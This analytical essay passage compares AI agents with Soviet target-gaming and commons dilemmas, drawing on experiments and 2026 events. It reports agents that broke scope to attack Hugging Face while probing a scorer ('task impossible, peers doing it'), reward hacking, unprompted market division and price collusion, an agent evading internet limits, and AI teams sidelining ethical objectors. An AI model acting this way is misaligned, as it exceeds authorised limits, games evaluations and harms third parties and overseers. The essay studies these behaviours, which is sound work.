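In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*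 (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside the intended scope and then gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it".

### Does the mechanism match?

Soviet managers could have given the same two reasons, because many had targets they could not meet honestly and colleagues who were falsifying their own reports. But the resemblance is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of excuses like these, and the reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its action.

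An agent that learns to game a reward in training can keep doing so after the reward is gone, so it might also investigate a scorer out of habit, even when nothing depends on its score. Researchers could test whether habit or pressure is the cause by giving copies of one agent easy, hard and impossible tasks, with and without a score. If the agent responds to pressure as the managers did, it should cheat mostly on impossible tasks that carry a score. If it looks for a scorer on unscored easy tasks, habit is the better explanation.

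The historical cases have been a good guide to when gaming occurs, but they may be of little use in predicting what stops it. By Harrison's reasoning about Soviet rings, a conspiracy of 700 should soon have produced an informer. Yet according to OpenAI's own report, the company found out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The tank workers at Cheliabinsk grumbled, but a group of similar programs may not, so an institution that relies on complaints may get no warning.

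### Can prices restrain an AI system?

Soviet planners also lacked market prices, and such prices might discourage AI systems from gaming. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models firms that give computing power to an AI agent. The agent divides this power between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a proxy score. It values both the firm's profit and the score, so it diverts power to the unauthorised task until it would value another unit equally in either use.

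If agents everywhere divert power, firms have a smaller supply of useful AI for their workers, so they want to employ fewer people and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

Suppose each agent controls 100 units of computing power. When *a* units do useful work, one more unit adds 100/√*a* to profit, and when *b* units are diverted, one more unit adds 500/(4 + *b*) to the score. If another unit of useful work always added 10 to profit, as it does when all 100 units do useful work, each agent would divert 46 units. But as all the agents divert power, useful work becomes scarcer and more valuable, so each agent stops at 36, where another unit adds 12.5 in either use. The higher price of useful work therefore reduces diversion by more than a fifth.

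Now suppose diversion also creates a risk of disaster, which lowers expected profits by 20 per cent but doesn't change the score. Useful work becomes less attractive, and diversion rises again, to about 43 units. In Pinter's model the risk grows with diversion, so an economy can settle into a state with either little diversion or a lot.

Prices restrain an agent only if it cares about profit. An agent that values only its score will ignore wages, and METR's judgement about the Hugging Face attack gives little reason to assume that agents in tests care about their owner's business. To gauge the magnitudes, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion "for now". Those answers are guesses, so we cannot infer from them how strongly prices restrain any real system.

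### Five programs and a lake

The first well-known test of AI agents on a commons was the GovSim simulation. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of a language model share a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, then saw what the others took and discussed it. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the 100-ton limit. Taking 10 tons each per month would sustain the lake and give each agent 120 tons after a year, while emptying it in the first month would give them an average of 20 tons.

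More than half of the fifteen models emptied the lake, or an equivalent pasture or river, within about two months. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the year in 8 of 15 runs, but in only 5 of 15 after a greedy newcomer joined. Conversation reduced overuse by 21 per cent, much as it had helped the students in Ostrom's laboratory. Agents also did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

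These results resemble Hardin's tragedy but may have a different cause. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most of the models could not work out the long-term effects of their catches, whereas Hardin's herders understand their situation perfectly and are trapped anyway. If poor reasoning is the cause, the problem should fade as models improve.

The evidence is mixed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave each of seven agents 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds, to keep or put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally, so an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Llama-3.3-70B, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment this one was based on. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length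 before answering, contributed 5.4.

But three versions of another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed between 9 and 13 tokens, and the version that reasoned most contributed most, so more reasoning does not always mean less cooperation. The agents could also join a group that allowed rewards and fines, where the most cooperative models hardly ever fined anyone, whereas people had used fines more than rewards.

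*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about the mechanism. In its experiment, four copies of a model drew on a shared energy reserve. They were told to keep their own electricity supply going and had no way to communicate. Models from three companies all preserved the reserve when demand was no greater than its maximum replenishment rate. When demand was 10 or 20 per cent above that rate, all three drew too much. At 20 per cent, by the fifth to seventh round, the average reserve had fallen below the level at which it replenishes fastest.

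The researchers then calculated that purely selfish users would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The agents behaved more like very impatient users, and so did worse than selfishness required, though simple miscalculation could produce the same pattern. Either way, these agents were not in Hardin's trap, where foresight does not help.

### When one user has more power

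The users of real commons are often unequal, unlike Hardin's herders. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of $120. Each round they take what they want, and then what remains doubles, up to a maximum of $120. An agent earns a third of a point for each dollar it takes, and every agent earns a quarter of a point for each dollar left in the pool. So taking a dollar raises the taker's score by about 0.08 points and lowers the group's total by 0.67, before counting the lost growth.

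The table combines Borah's results for six models, with five runs each.

| Who shares the pool | Runs in which it lasted all 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| Four equal agents | 90% |
| Three agents and a "boss" who chooses last | 47% |
| Three agents and a "king" who chooses last and has no limit | 23% |
| The same, but the king can lie about the size of the pool | 13% |

When all the agents were equal, five of the six models in Borah's study preserved the pool every time, which counts against the claim that a social dilemma is enough to ruin a commons. GPT-4o was one of the five, although it had failed in almost half of its GovSim runs. Unlike the agents in GovSim, Borah's earned something from whatever they left behind. The difference in GPT-4o's results fits Ostrom's view that the outcome depends heavily on the rules.

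GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run with a boss and in none with a king. Groups with a king earned 185 points in total on average, while each of the four agents in an equal group earned about 231. Even a GPT-5 king that kept all its group's points would therefore have earned less than an ordinary member of an equal group.

Both Borah and Piatti's team set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so five runs of one model are much less informative than five villages. A result for 30 runs therefore describes the behaviour of six models.

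### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents that shared a lake propose laws, written as short computer programs, and pass them by majority vote. Rehm tested eight models in 40 runs for each set of conditions. When fish were plentiful, the share of communities that lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75 per cent with them. This is encouraging for Ostrom's view, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six such comparisons.

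When the lake could not feed all five agents, laws raised the share only from 0 to 2.5 per cent. The agents often proposed removing a member so that the others could survive, then voted against it. In a separate test, the same removal law passed in 8 per cent of votes when a preview named the agent who would be removed, and in 55 per cent when the removal would come later. Törbel protected its pasture by keeping out newcomers, which is easier than expelling a neighbour. A store of savings helped Rehm's agents more than laws did, raising the share to 27.5 per cent, and nearly all of those communities kept all five members.

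Adding one sentence to the instructions could raise agents' support for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Results like these show how a model behaves under particular instructions, not that it has a fixed character.

### Agents that have read Hardin

The training data of language models almost certainly includes accounts of the tragedy of the commons, and for newer models it may include descriptions of GovSim itself. A model that recognises the scenario might take less because the story is a warning against overuse, or take everything because textbooks call that the rational choice. Either way, researchers would be testing its memory as well as its tendency to cooperate.

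There is some evidence that the story matters. GovSim's lake, pasture and river scenarios follow the same arithmetic, yet the models did better with the lake. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the other two are harder because the agents must keep track of two things, such as sheep and grass. The models' training data may also contain more about villages that manage their fish well than about herders who manage their pasture well. A better test would use an unfamiliar resource with new numbers. The energy reserve comes closer to that. The agents failed there under scarcity, but they also could not talk to one another, so the unfamiliar setting may not be why they failed.

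### Cooperation that nobody ordered

Hundreds of the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together very effectively on something their owner did not want, so this was not a coordination failure. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern, citing experiments in which AI agents divided up markets without being told to. It proposes governing such agents with monitoring, rewards and sanctions, much as a village governs its graziers.

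*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that systems can each do exactly what their designers specified and still cause harm together. In its invented opening example, rival booking programs make phantom reservations that leave fully booked restaurants with empty tables. It also cites research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. Keeping prices high is successful cooperation for the sellers, as it was for the manufacturers of cathode-ray tubes, but customers pay more. Training agents to cooperate better with one another could therefore make some problems worse.

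### Consultancies staffed by AI

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents that shared a goal. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes most of the models they tested. In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents advised a business, and each of these tasks was based on a case in which an American regulator had penalised a company. In one, they advised a regional bank on raising its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis.

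Teams of agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.1 gave more profitable and less ethical advice than single agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' consulting proposals scored 0.55 higher for business value and 0.48 lower for ethics. An AI model assigned these scores, but human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72. Single agents refused more tasks, which accounted for about a fifth of the difference.

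The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, managers divided the work into narrow assignments, and the agents dropped any concern their assignment did not mention. They did well on their assignments, but each assignment was only a proxy for the whole job. The English eye hospital neglected its follow-up appointments in much the same way. Second, when an agent did raise an ethical objection, the others ignored that agent and stopped emailing it.

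With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting task and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics, and they claim only that such gaps exist in some realistic cases. The improvement in one generation is also a reason not to assume that AI organisations must repeat the failures of human ones.

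### Racing and restraint in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The history of social dilemmas would suggest this outcome, since a company that pauses alone may lose its position without making anyone safer.

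Later in the year, however, companies stopped some of their work. The table draws on posts by OpenAI and Anthropic from August and September, and on reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| Company | What it held back | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
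| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Other training and tool use by its most capable models | An agent in training had evaded limits on its internet access |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope |

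These pauses were unilateral, since no agreement required them and rivals carried on. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced a new Gemini model on 30 September. The August pauses were probably a small sacrifice, because OpenAI restarted its largest run within weeks and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Giving up a planned release in October was a larger one.

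All of these pauses followed an incident or a bad test result, which makes them weaker evidence of restraint. A company whose agents break into other firms risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so it may gain from pausing whatever its rivals do. The United States was in a similar position when it cut its CFCs. A clear counterexample to the claim about groups would be a company holding back a profitable system that mainly endangers other people, while a rival is about to release something similar. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because OpenAI shelved it after its own tests, before the public had it. None of the pauses comes near the verified, year-long halt that would refute Dasdan's theory.

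People caught in a coordination failure should welcome a limit that binds everybody, and some people at AI companies did. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and staff at AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to match it. Slowing down was left to a future agreement, as one would expect if it is the step that would most disadvantage a company acting alone.

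Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, on the other hand, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. If he meant it, at least one company would not choose a slower race, so the current race is not a coordination failure for the companies as a whole. Support for regulation is also ambiguous evidence, since large companies can sometimes afford to comply with new rules more easily than smaller competitors.

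On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and nobody can enforce it in court. Unenforced promises helped the students in Ostrom's experiments, but they could see the group's total after each round, and they were promising to limit the activity that caused the harm. The accord's measures may make companies more careful, but they do not limit how fast anyone builds more capable systems.

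### Where history is still needed

Testing a particular model is now the best way to find out whether it will cheat on a particular test. A few hundred trials with an independent check are better evidence than any number of examples from Soviet factories, which are mainly useful for suggesting what to vary in the trials, such as whether the target is achievable. Experiments are also better evidence than analogy about how small groups of today's agents behave on short tasks. For instance, they showed that some agents ruin a resource through short-sightedness, which the story of the herders would not have suggested.

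Experiments that last 12 rounds cannot show what happens to an institution over many years, and the companies' record of restraint covers only a few months. History is therefore still the best evidence about whether emergency measures become lasting rules, and whether organisations keep a voluntary promise the first time breaking it would be very profitable. If each company chooses and pays its own outside auditor under the White House accord, the credit-rating agencies before 2008 are a better guide to how strict those auditors will be than any experiment with a simulated lake.
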